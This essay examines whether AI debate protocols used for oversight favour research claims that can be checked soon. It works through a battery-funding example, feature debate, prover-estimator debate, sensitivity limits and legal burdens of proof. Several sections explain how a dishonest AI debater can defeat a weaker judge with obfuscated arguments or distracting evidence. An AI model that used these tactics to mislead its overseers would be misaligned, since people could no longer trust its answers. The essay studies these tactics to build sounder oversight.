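# Why adversarial argument favors research claims with near-term checkable evidence

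## What happens when a research direction is put to debate?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Developers can train a system by rewarding the answers people prefer, but this stops working once the answers are too complicated for anyone to tell good from bad. A second system, rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, might help people judge such answers.

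Debate seems well suited to choosing which research to pursue, because specialists know more than the people who hold the budget and disagree with one another. It may well be used this way as AI systems take on more research work. But projects differ greatly in how soon anyone can find out whether they worked. When one advocate defends a speculative idea and the other asks for evidence that doesn't exist yet, the second may have the easier task. Whether that is true depends on what makes debate work.

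### How AI debate works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge, either a person or an AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries only to maximize its chance of winning. A debater gains from caution only if it helps persuade the judge. After training, people can skip the argument and take the opening answer, because a debater that expects an attack does best to open with an answer that will survive one.

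Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The first says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They discuss almost none of the hundreds of other considerations that affect the choice. But if both debaters are skilled, each has picked its strongest line of argument, so the result on that line is evidence about all the others they left out.

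Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical matter that could hold for some questions and fail for others. Where it holds, they hope for an honest equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by arguing for an answer other than the true one.

Counting prime numbers illustrates why lying would be harder. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of those fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge could never have counted all the primes but can check whether one number is prime, so Bob can expose Alice's lie.

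The experiment in the 2018 paper has the same structure. A judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate version, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and it could choose misleading pixels but not misreport them. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

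The argument for debate fails if the judge cannot check the pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the judge never gets to see the coin. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up that calls for experiments with human debaters, therefore lists "some checkable facts" among its requirements for a debate task.

### Why a research direction is a hard case

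Suppose the question is which of two projects to fund. The answer depends on what each project will eventually yield, which is not yet determined.

Debate is much better suited to finished research than to proposed research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which one AI agent has completed a social science study and a second AI looks for flaws in it. The first may defend a modeling assumption by claiming that most of the published literature supports it. The second picks one of those papers, and the dispute narrows until a person can judge what is left. All the papers in that dispute already exist. An advocate for a study that nobody has started can cite some existing evidence, but the most important evidence will arrive only if the project goes ahead.

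When a research direction is debated, the debaters have only partial information, as does the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) instead models debaters who both see the true state of the world before the argument starts, and it treats partial information only as a possible extension. The central claim concerns lies, so it applies much less to two advocates who each sincerely believe in their own project. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) raises the related difficulty that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one.

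The advocates may find it hard to turn what they know into arguments a judge can check. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on a project that tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They concluded that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. Some expert knowledge comes from having seen many cases, plausibly including a researcher's sense that an idea is promising.

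Work on automated research faces the same obstacle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, class the allocation of resources between research directions as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, distinguishes correctness from significance. People can often check whether a particular step is correct, but the significance of the work, which is what a funder is paying for, may become clear only years later.

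Irving and colleagues propose that when nobody can answer a question, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. This is sensible when the alternative is a confident falsehood, but a funder with one grant to give must still choose a recipient.

Experiments on debate don't show how well it judges research directions whose right answer is unknown, because experimenters need to know the answer to tell whether debate found it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate only in verifiable domains. Even when the answer is known, results vary with the judge, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports.

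### Two projects, and what each is worth

Suppose a funder can back one of two battery projects, each costing 8 units. The first is a checkable project, meaning that somebody can test its main claims soon and cheaply. It is a trial of a known additive in a new type of cell, with results in six months. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and is then worth 12 units. The second is a long shot, meaning that it will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. It aims at a battery chemistry that nobody has built, and it succeeds only if the material can be made, conducts, stays stable, survives thousands of charges, and is cheap to produce in bulk. Each of these five conditions holds with probability one half, independently of the others, and if all five hold the project is worth 400 units. Either project is worth nothing if it fails.

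Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the long shot, the probability is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32.

| | Checkable project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.9 | 1/32 (about 3.1%) |
| Value if it succeeds | 12 | 400 |
| Expected value | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Expected value minus cost | 2.8 | 4.5 |

For a funder who cares about the total return over many grants, the long shot is the better bet by 1.7 units, even though it fails 31 times out of 32. A funder who can make only one grant, and would be ruined if it failed, may reasonably prefer the safer project, but that preference comes from the funder's risk tolerance and has nothing to do with debate.

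If everyone accepted the numbers in the table, there would be nothing to argue about. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes this point about simple gambles, where a lying debater can hardly compete because an expected-value calculation proves the answer. A debate over research is mostly about the inputs, which here are the one-halves and the 400.

Waiting for the results is of limited help in judging a debate over a single long shot. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment about research, gives a system the literature up to a cutoff date and checks its decisions against later literature. This is informative over many questions, but a single long shot will almost always fail, so whoever argued against it will look right even when the funder should have taken the bet. Barnes and Christiano give a simple example of the same problem. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and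 a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, a rule that simply rewards the better answer will favor the dishonest debater 98% of the time.

### The bias, and the discount that isn't one

The bias is a tendency to favor the checkable project by more than its expected value warrants. It can be measured by how large the long shot's payoff must be before the judge switches sides. If the long shot has a 1 in 32 chance of success, a payoff of about 346 gives it the same expected value as the checkable project, 10.8. A judge who accepts the probabilities but switches only when the payoff reaches 600 requires an expected value of 18.75 from the long shot, and is therefore biased by about 8 units.

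A judge often shouldn't accept the stated probabilities. The figure of 400 probably came from someone who wants the grant. If the judge has good reason to think such figures run a third too high, the right number is 300, the expected value falls to about 9.4, and the checkable project should win. This discount for weak evidence is justified, but AI judges may need to be reminded to apply it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports on a test called SoundnessBench, in which twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. This suggests that an AI model rating proposals by itself tends to be too generous, which is some reason to doubt that every judge will be hard on long shots.

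An argument can also deserve suspicion because a small error would overturn it. In Li and colleagues' literature example, the claim that two-thirds of the papers support an assumption can survive a few mistakes, but the claim that 50 out of 99 support it fails if a single one of those 50 is wrong. Li and colleagues call the second kind of argument sensitive and propose that a debater who relies on one should lose. The case for the long shot is certainly sensitive. Lowering the probability of each of the five conditions from 0.5 to 0.48 cuts the expected value to about 10.2 and reverses the ranking, and nobody can estimate the prospects of an unbuilt battery to within two percentage points.

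But a small change can also raise the estimate. At 0.52, the long shot is worth about 15.2. A judge who sees this should be unsure which project is better, and that isn't a reason to mark either one down. Uncertainty about the probability itself isn't a reason either. Suppose the judge thinks the long shot's chance of success is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 16. The average is still 1 in 32, and the expected value is still 12.5. To discount the long shot, the judge needs some reason to think the estimate is too high. Being unable to verify the estimate isn't by itself such a reason, and a judge who treats it as one is biased toward checkable claims.

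### How the debate might go

Suppose Alice argues for the long shot and Bob for the checkable project. Alice starts with the table, where a 1-in-32 chance of 400 has a higher expected value than a 9-in-10 chance of 12. Bob accepts the arithmetic but asks where she got the one-half probability of conductivity. Alice replies that chemists have made four related compounds and two of them conduct. Bob points out that four is a small sample and that it doesn't include the compound she proposes to make.

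Bob then argues his own case. He says engineers have tried the additive in ten types of cell and it worked in nine. He offers the lab records to the judge, who checks them and finds nine successes. Bob adds that in six months everyone will know whether he was right about the new cell, whereas Alice can't name a date by which anyone could check her figure of 400.

Alice replies that a quick result is valuable only if what it measures is valuable, and that Bob's best outcome is 12. Bob returns to conductivity and says that at 0.4, Alice's own calculation gives 10, less than his 10.8. Alice agrees, but adds that at 0.6 it gives 15. Neither has evidence that would move the judge from one conductivity figure to the other.

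Neither debater has said anything false. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of Alice's trouble. They suggested that when an argument combines uncertain claims, debaters should state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak claim only if its defender has overstated it. Alice stated her confidence as one half, and her evidence fits that. Under this rule, Bob's questions about conductivity shouldn't count against her, though Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

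A judge who follows the rule has to compare 12.5 with 10.8 and has little confidence in the first figure. The sample instruction in the 2018 paper instead asks which debater "said the most useful true thing". A judge who follows that instruction compares a set of lab records that checked out from one debater with a multiplication from the other.

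## Why is a speculative claim easier to attack than to defend?

Alice's claim that the battery will work is hard to defend partly because it is conjunctive, meaning it is true only if several conditions all hold. Her battery has to meet five conditions, so Alice has to support all five, while Bob has to refute only one. Theorists of AI debate have worked out how much this imbalance matters and when a change in the rules can offset it.

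### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey study the imbalance in a simplified model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value, and the question is about some of those values. In the simplest case, each feature is either 1 or 0, and the question is whether certain features are all 1. Both debaters see the whole list. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns making N arguments each, with each argument revealing one feature. The judge starts with the correct odds for every feature and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A debater scores well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief.

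The judge can check any single feature, so a debater gains nothing by misreporting one. Any failure in this model therefore occurs even though every statement is true, as in the argument between Alice and Bob.

Suppose the five battery conditions are independent, each has an even chance of being true, and all five are in fact true. Alice and Bob can each make two arguments. The judge starts by giving the claim a 1 in 32 chance of being true. Alice reveals that the material can be made, which raises the judge's estimate to 1 in 16. Bob reveals something irrelevant, such as the color of the casing, and the estimate doesn't change. Alice then reveals that the material conducts, which raises the estimate to 1 in 8, and Bob adds another irrelevant fact. The debate ends with three conditions still open, so the judge's estimate stays at 1 in 8 even though the claim is true.

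If one condition fails, say stability, Bob reveals this and the judge's estimate drops to 0, where it stays whatever Alice reveals afterwards. Kovařík and Carey call such questions "unfair" because one side needs more complex arguments than the other. If there are K conditions and each side can make N arguments, where N is less than K, the defender of a true conjunction can raise the judge's estimate only to (½)^(K − N), while the attacker of a false one needs a single argument, however large K is.

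Both debaters can foresee that the judge will finish at 1/8, so they do best to open with 1/8, even though they can see that the answer is 1. If both told the truth, either could gain by switching to 1/8, so there is no honest equilibrium.

More time would fix this. With five arguments each, Alice could take the judge all the way to 1. Proposition 9 in the paper states that a debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on no more than N features, since either debater can then reveal all of them without help. Proposition 10 shows that this guarantee is lost at N + 1 features, where the worst-case error can be as large as 1 and the average error is ½ for some questions.

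The proof of the worst case uses features that can take any value from 0 to 1, and a claim that is true only if every feature is exactly 1. The judge assigns this probability 0 in advance, so the judge's belief stays at 0 until Alice has revealed the last feature. Yes-or-no features would be easier for Alice, because the judge's belief would already be ½ with one feature still hidden. The average figure comes from a different question, whether the number of 1s is odd. As long as any feature is hidden, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

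These errors don't cancel out over many debates. In the 1 world out of 32 where all five conditions hold, the judge finishes with a 1/8 belief that the battery works. In the other 31, Bob reveals a failure and the judge finishes at 0. The judge's average final belief is therefore 1/256, which is one-eighth of the battery's actual 1/32 chance of working.

This happens because the judge in the model ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, a simplification Kovařík and Carey point out. A shrewder judge would reason that Bob can see every feature and would have revealed any failed condition. Since Bob talked about the casing instead, this judge would conclude that all five conditions hold. But this inference works only if Bob knows the facts. In an argument over an unbuilt battery, Bob doesn't know whether the material conducts, so his failure to show that it doesn't is very weak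 evidence that it does.

The model also makes Alice's position look worse than it is in one respect. A judge who ends at a probability of 1/8 and multiplies it by 400 gets 50 units, far more than the 10.8 that Bob's project is worth, so the error of 7/8 wouldn't change the decision. The error does harm if the judge decides by asking whether the battery will work, because a 1 in 8 chance suggests that it won't.

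Bob can also use up Alice's time with what Kovařík and Carey call "distracting evidence", in which the attacker reveals an unlikely problem that happens to have an equally unlikely fix. The judge's belief drops to 0 until the defender uses an argument to reveal the fix. If the fix has several parts, the defender needs several arguments to answer one. For example, Bob might say that the electrolyte corrodes the electrode. Alice then has to explain that a coating prevents this, that the coating lets ions through, and that it survives heat, which leaves her no arguments to address whether the battery is worth building.

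Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes their scores a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. A funder who used this test would miss the problem in the battery example, because the judge finishes at 1/8 in either order.

A speculative project is easy to attack to the extent that it needs many things to go right and most of them are still unsettled. Some speculative claims don't need many things to go right. If Alice claimed that at least one of five untried chemistries will work, a single success would prove her right, and Bob would have to rule out all five to prove her wrong. Bob's additive does depend on many conditions, but other people settled most of them long ago.

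### Making the attacker name the flaw

Debaters in feature debate can reveal individual facts, but they can't make a broad claim and challenge the opponent to find something wrong with it. Irving and colleagues were counting on such claims, and Kovařík and Carey consider them an especially promising addition. With them, Alice could say that all five conditions hold, and Bob would have to name one that fails. The judge would check only that one, and Bob would lose if it held. A true five-part claim would then take no more effort to defend than a false one takes to attack.

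This works only if a debater who knows that a claim is false can also find the error. Barnes and Christiano ran into debates where a dishonest debater broke the argument for a false claim into many steps, so that both debaters knew at least one step was wrong but neither could tell which. They call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false. But to say which interval contains a factor, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

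If the judge rules against the honest debater for failing to identify the flawed step, the dishonest debater wins. But if the judge accepts the reply "I can't tell you which step is wrong, but one of them is", anyone can use the same reply against a true argument. Barnes and Christiano looked for a visible feature that would separate flawed arguments from sound ones, and didn't find a reliable one. Honest arguments about their physics problems could also be long and depend on many steps all being true.

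A skeptic can similarly tell Alice that one of her five conditions will fail, though nobody knows which. This objection is fair against most long shots, and it is correct for 31 out of 32 claims like hers. A judge who hears it from Bob can't tell from the argument alone whether Alice's claim is the exception.

One solution is to allow a broad claim only if the debater could write out the whole argument for it in a form people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that debate works under this requirement, with a judge who needs to check only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning was short. The alternative is to let debaters leave most of the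 argument unwritten, but restrict the kind of argument they may use.

### A limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol limits how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. The designers choose the limit, written ρ (rho), before the debate begins.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She breaks it into smaller questions and answers each of them. Both sides have agreed on how the smaller answers combine, for example "all must hold" or "most must hold". If her smaller answers don't add up to her main answer, she loses.
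3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller questions at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice has to break that question down in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, d, the judge checks the one small answer that is left. Alice wins if it is right.

Bob has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know where her mistake is. The protocol works against obfuscated arguments because the limit on sensitivity guarantees that a false conclusion rests on enough wrong answers to give Bob a decent chance of picking one at random.

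The exact measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of smaller answers an overturning set if changing every answer in the set, and no others, would reverse Alice's conclusion. Give each overturning set B a weight w(B). The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible without overloading any single answer. It is the solution to a linear program, a problem in which one maximizes a sum under constraints that are also sums:

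- maximize the sum of w(B) over all overturning sets B,
- with every w(B) at least 0,
- and, for each answer i, the sum of w(B) over the sets that contain i at most 1.

Suppose Alice says that all n claims in a conjunction are true. Each claim is then an overturning set by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is n.

For a two-thirds majority, the total weight of the overturning sets is 4. Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 papers support an assumption, and the agreed rule is that more than half must do so. Her conclusion is overturned only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Every overturning set therefore contains at least 15 of those papers, and since no paper can carry a weight of more than 1, the total can't exceed 60 ÷ 15, or 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrong paper by picking at random from her 60. With a conjunction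 of n claims, there may be only one error, and a random pick then has a 1 in n chance of finding it.

| What Alice claims | Sensitivity | Allowed under a limit of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 papers support the assumption | 4 | Yes |
| 50 of 99 papers support the assumption | 50 | No |
| All five battery conditions hold | 5 | No |
| The battery fails because one condition fails | 1 | Yes |

So with the limit at 4, an Alice who truthfully says that all five conditions hold loses at once, before the judge has checked any of them. Someone who truthfully says that the battery will fail doesn't have this problem. If only the stability condition fails, the only way to reverse the conclusion is to change the answer about stability, so the sensitivity is 1. The random pick must land on stability, the judge checks it, and the person denying the claim wins. The sensitivity is still 1 if several conditions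 fail, because all of those answers would have to change together.

Alice can get under the limit by splitting her claim in stages. She might first split it into two parts, that the material can be made and conducts, and that it is stable, durable and cheap, which gives this step a sensitivity of 2. She then splits each part into its separate conditions, in steps with sensitivities of 2 and 3. Every step is now within the limit, but Bob's random picks may find a single false condition only 1 time in 6, so the judge would have to run the debate many times to be confident of catching it.

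Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. If Alice's main answer is false, one run of the debate catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the sensitivity of each step and d is the number of rounds. To be nearly certain of catching her, the judge has to run the debate roughly ρ^d times, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the question. For stable arguments, this is much less work than checking every small claim. With 99 parts at every step and three rounds, there are 970,299 small claims, but if each step has a sensitivity of 4, ρ^d is only 64. Debate doesn't reduce the work for a conjunction. However Alice groups its n parts, some part will have at most a 1 in n chance of being picked, so the judge may as well check all n.

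They also prove that no cleverer protocol can avoid the need for so many questions. If an argument has d rounds and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker must put at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions to the judge to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument. In the example with a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 52 questions. The proof assumes that all the small claims are different. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the protocol can ask people for verdicts but can't examine how they reach them. Li and colleagues think relaxing this second assumption somewhat could lead to better protocols, though they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

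The penalty on conjunctions thus reflects a general difficulty in finding one mistake among many claims by sampling. This difficulty matters most when there are thousands of claims. Alice has only five, and if the judge could check them, five checks would settle them all. Her problem is that nobody can check whether a material conducts before somebody has made it. The theorems give the number of checks a judge needs, assuming that each check is possible.

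### Why the earlier protocol needed the same condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already reached the same restriction differently, through a protocol they first released in 2025 and corrected in July 2026. In this protocol, called prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into parts, and Bob (the estimator) states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward increases with the size of the error she correctly points out.

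This protects Bob against obfuscated arguments, because he no longer has to locate the flaw to win. Suppose Alice makes a false claim with a hundred parts, one of which is wrong, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob says each part has a 1% chance of being false. Alice can't find a part where he is far off, so she earns almost nothing.

But the same reply works against a true claim. Suppose all five battery conditions hold, but Bob says exactly one fails and each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives the whole claim a probability of zero, but gives each condition an 80% chance of holding. He is completely wrong about the whole claim but only 20 percentage points off on any one condition, so Alice has little to gain by exposing him.

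To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of at most ε in the probability of each part change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the battery example, errors of 0.2 change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is at least 5. In the paper's own example, the claim is that most studies show a drug to be effective, two-thirds of them do, and ρ is 4. These figures match the table because stability and fractional block sensitivity are the same thing, as the paper proves. An earlier version of the paper defined stability by the conditional probability of each part given the others, which made the main theorem wrong. The 2026 correction uses the probability of each part alone.

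An honest Bob can beat a false claim on average, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, even if her argument is unstable. But Alice needs a stable argument to win with a true claim. Sometimes every argument she could feasibly make for a true claim is unstable, and the protocol then rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring "on the side of safety" and argue that it is unavoidable, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

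Rejecting whatever can't be verified is sensible when supervising AI systems. If the protocol rejects a true answer, people lose a useful answer, but if it accepts a false one, they may act on something dangerous. For a research funder, the relative harm of the two errors is nearly reversed. Backing a battery that fails loses 8 units, while turning down one that would have worked forgoes 392. Most long shots do fail, so a funder can't accept every unstable argument either. But a funder who borrows a debate protocol from AI safety gets one designed to favor rejection, which is the error that loses the funder more.

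The newer protocol, from Li and colleagues, has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, but a debater still cannot win with a true but fragile claim under either one. Under Li and colleagues' rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and only if the estimator can adapt to the prover's strategy.

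### Do fragile arguments deserve suspicion?

Li and colleagues consider their limit natural. They say "one should be very suspicious" of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if a single step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability in almost the same terms.

Small errors tend to matter more when a conclusion requires several conditions to all hold than when it rests on a majority of papers. If a judge assesses each of the five battery conditions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, the judge will get all five right only 59% of the time. By contrast, if 10% of the 60 supporting papers turn out not to support the assumption, that removes 6 papers, and it would take 15 to change the conclusion.

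This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that all five conditions hold. Alice, however, said that there is a 1 in 32 chance of all five holding, and that the battery is worth the money at those odds. Her figure already allows for the failure of any one condition. A judge who accepts it and then marks her down because her project depends on five things at once counts the same risk twice. Both protocols deal with claims that are either true or false, and their built-in suspicion is justified for such claims, but not for a bet whose odds its advocate has stated honestly.

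The judge may doubt the odds, and Alice's kind of claim is hard to defend against that doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an optimistic hope that all the questions people care about fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step, but a computer can check each one. Others, such as most findings in empirical science, rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, and no single piece matters much. Future protocols could then treat the two groups separately. A long shot like Alice's fits neither group, because it depends on every step, as a proof does, but each step is an uncertain guess about the physical world that no computer can check.

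### Could Alice argue from past cases?

Both protocols let the defender choose how to break a claim down, and one stable argument is enough. So Alice could argue from a track record instead of the five conditions. She might say that, of 3,200 similar projects, 100 succeeded, which is 1 in 32. A project worth 400 beats Bob's 10.8 if its chance of success is above 2.7%, so she needs at least 87 successes out of 3,200. A single mistake would no longer overturn her conclusion, because Bob would have to show that at least 14 of her 100 successes weren't successes.

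This still fails a limit of 4. The sensitivity is 100 ÷ 14, about 7, which is worse than the 5 Alice started with, because her margin of 100 over 87 is thin. With 115 successes she would pass, because Bob would have to knock out 29 of them, and 115 ÷ 29 is just under 4. At that rate the long shot has an expected value of about 14.4. A judge who enforced the limit would therefore require about a third more from the long shot than the 10.8 that Bob's project offers, a bias of 3.6 units. Alice still gains from using a track record, because its sensitivity falls as the project looks better, whereas a five-part conjunction has a sensitivity of 5 no matter how much the battery would be worth.

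The restatement also makes Bob's position harder to defend if he has to prove it. Suppose the record showed only 60 successes, and Bob had to establish that the number is below 87. He would be wrong if 27 of the 3,140 recorded failures were really successes. A random check of those failures might find such a mistake only once in about 116 tries, so Bob's argument has a sensitivity of 116, far over the limit. The person defending the long shot has the fragile argument when the debate is about whether five conditions hold, but the person denying that the success rate is high enough has it when the debate is about how often such projects succeed. Which argument is fragile therefore depends on how the question is worded and which side has to prove its case.

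The weak point in Alice's new argument is the word "similar". Her 3,200 cases help her only if they are a good guide to her battery and were successes of comparable value. Bob will say that most of them were drugs or software and that none involved her chemistry. If he is right, the sample size is irrelevant. The judge can test whether enough of the cases succeeded by looking some up at random, but whether they resemble hers is a single judgment, and the people best placed to make it are specialists who may be unable to explain their reasons.

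Alice could choose a narrower group, such as new battery chemistries, where the resemblance is closer, but then she might have only 32 cases and one success. Her argument would be excellent by the standard of fractional block sensitivity, which is 1 here because Bob only has to check whether the single success was real. But it would be poor evidence about her chances. If the true rate were 1%, well below what she needs, a group of 32 would still contain at least one success more than a quarter of the time. Sensitivity measures how hard it is to find an error in the record, not how well the record predicts the next case, which is the harder problem when successes are rare.

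Bob also has to argue from past cases, since nobody has tried his additive in the new cell. But his ten cases all involve the same additive in cells much like the new one, so the judge has little reason to doubt that they are comparable. A track record helps Alice most if her project is much like earlier long shots, but the newer her idea is, the fewer such cases she can find.

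## Who has to prove what, and how much does that decide?

If Alice can't find good precedents for her battery and nobody can test it yet, the judge will still be unsure when the debate ends but will have to pick a winner anyway. Courts often face this problem, so lawyers have worked out rules for it. A debate over research relies on similar rules, even if nobody has written them down.

### The rules for deciding under doubt

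The burden of proof determines which side loses if the judge remains unconvinced. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, to distinguish it from the burden of production, which is the duty to offer some evidence on a point or lose that point. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) explains that the burden of persuasion stays with one side throughout a trial, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. It also mentions a tactical burden, the need to reply when the other side is ahead.

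The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A presumption lets the judge infer one thing from another until someone shows otherwise. For example, a court may presume a person dead if they disappeared without explanation more than seven years ago (Walton 1988, *Burden of Proof*).

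| Rule | What it settles in the battery debate |
|---|---|
| Burden of production | Who has to show the judge some evidence about conductivity |
| Burden of persuasion | Who loses if the judge can't tell which project is better |
| Presumption | Whether the judge assumes that an untested material doesn't conduct |
| Standard of proof | How probable it must be that the battery will work |

A high standard of proof doesn't automatically put the burden of production on the person making the claim. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows why with a negligence case in which both sides have a reliable videotape of what happened, the judge knows this, and everyone expects the plaintiff to win if nobody plays the tape. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it, so if nobody does, the judge can conclude that the defendant was negligent, even if the standard of proof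 is 99%.

A funder can separate the two rules in the same way. It can require Alice to present whatever evidence she has without requiring her to show that the battery will probably work.

### How "where is your evidence?" moves the burden

Walton and Macagno discuss an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law. A wants M to invest in a property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. B can win without saying anything, because M keeps his money as long as he has doubts. Wigmore called A's burden "the risk of nonpersuasion".

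Alice and Bob both want the funder's money. If the funder were choosing between funding Alice's battery and keeping the money, Alice would be in A's position. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only has to cast doubt on it. A choice between two projects is a dispute, so Bob has to show that his project is the better use of 8 units.

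When Bob asks Alice for her evidence that the material conducts, and she starts defending her figure, they shift from comparing projects to arguing about Alice's battery alone. Bob can win that argument by leaving the judge in doubt. He has given good evidence that his additive works, but he hasn't argued that it is worth more than a 1 in 32 chance of 400.

Walton describes a similar mistake in parliament. An opposition member asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage" cutbacks, and the government replies that it is doing its best to proceed humanely. The government leaves the word "savage" unchallenged, when it could have asked him to justify it. Walton credits the general advice to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, who compared a speaker who makes this mistake to an army that leaves a strong fort and loses in the open field. Bob likewise assumes in his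 question that a project without direct evidence should lose to one that has it. Alice can ask him to defend that assumption, though she still has to explain where her own figures come from.

People may put the burden on the proposer without prompting. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) cites experiments by Jeremy Bailenson in which people tended to place the burden of proof on whoever started an argument. Someone with a new research idea usually has to start the argument. The experiments concerned everyday arguments, so they don't show how large the effect would be among funders.

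### Should one side have more to prove?

Dare and Kingsbury argue that unequal burdens of proof are rarely justified when the aim is to find the truth. They think criminal trials and formal debates, which have other aims, have misled people. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A debating competition tests the speakers' skill. Safety is another exception. If a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is safe, the owner should have to show that it is, because a fall is much worse than leaving a gutter uncleaned.

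In science, they say, a new theory often seems to carry a heavier burden of proof than the established one, even though the burden is the same. Supporters of the established theory can point to evidence that other people gathered long ago, so they have less left to do. This fairly describes part of Bob's advantage. His lab records are good evidence, and a judge who gives them more weight than Alice's four related compounds isn't holding her to a stricter standard.

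Their example of a burden of proof that really was too heavy is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for a bacterium in 1983, and the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, one of eight it refused out of 67. In 1988 the two ran a double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment, and the result clearly supported their claim. The US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

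Dare and Kingsbury acknowledge a reply to this, quoting a critic who says the existing drugs healed about 95% of patients within several weeks and were very safe, while the early antibiotics had side effects. Doctors may therefore have been right to want strong evidence before changing what they prescribed. But this is a much weaker reason for turning down a conference paper, since accepting one doesn't change anyone's treatment. It would also be a weak reason for refusing to fund a trial, because people can reasonably test an idea long before they would act on it.

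### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Bob could say that if Alice's material conducted, somebody would have shown it by now. This is an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks list it as a fallacy, but Walton points out that it is often reasonable. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man is a spy, the investigators can tentatively conclude that he isn't one.

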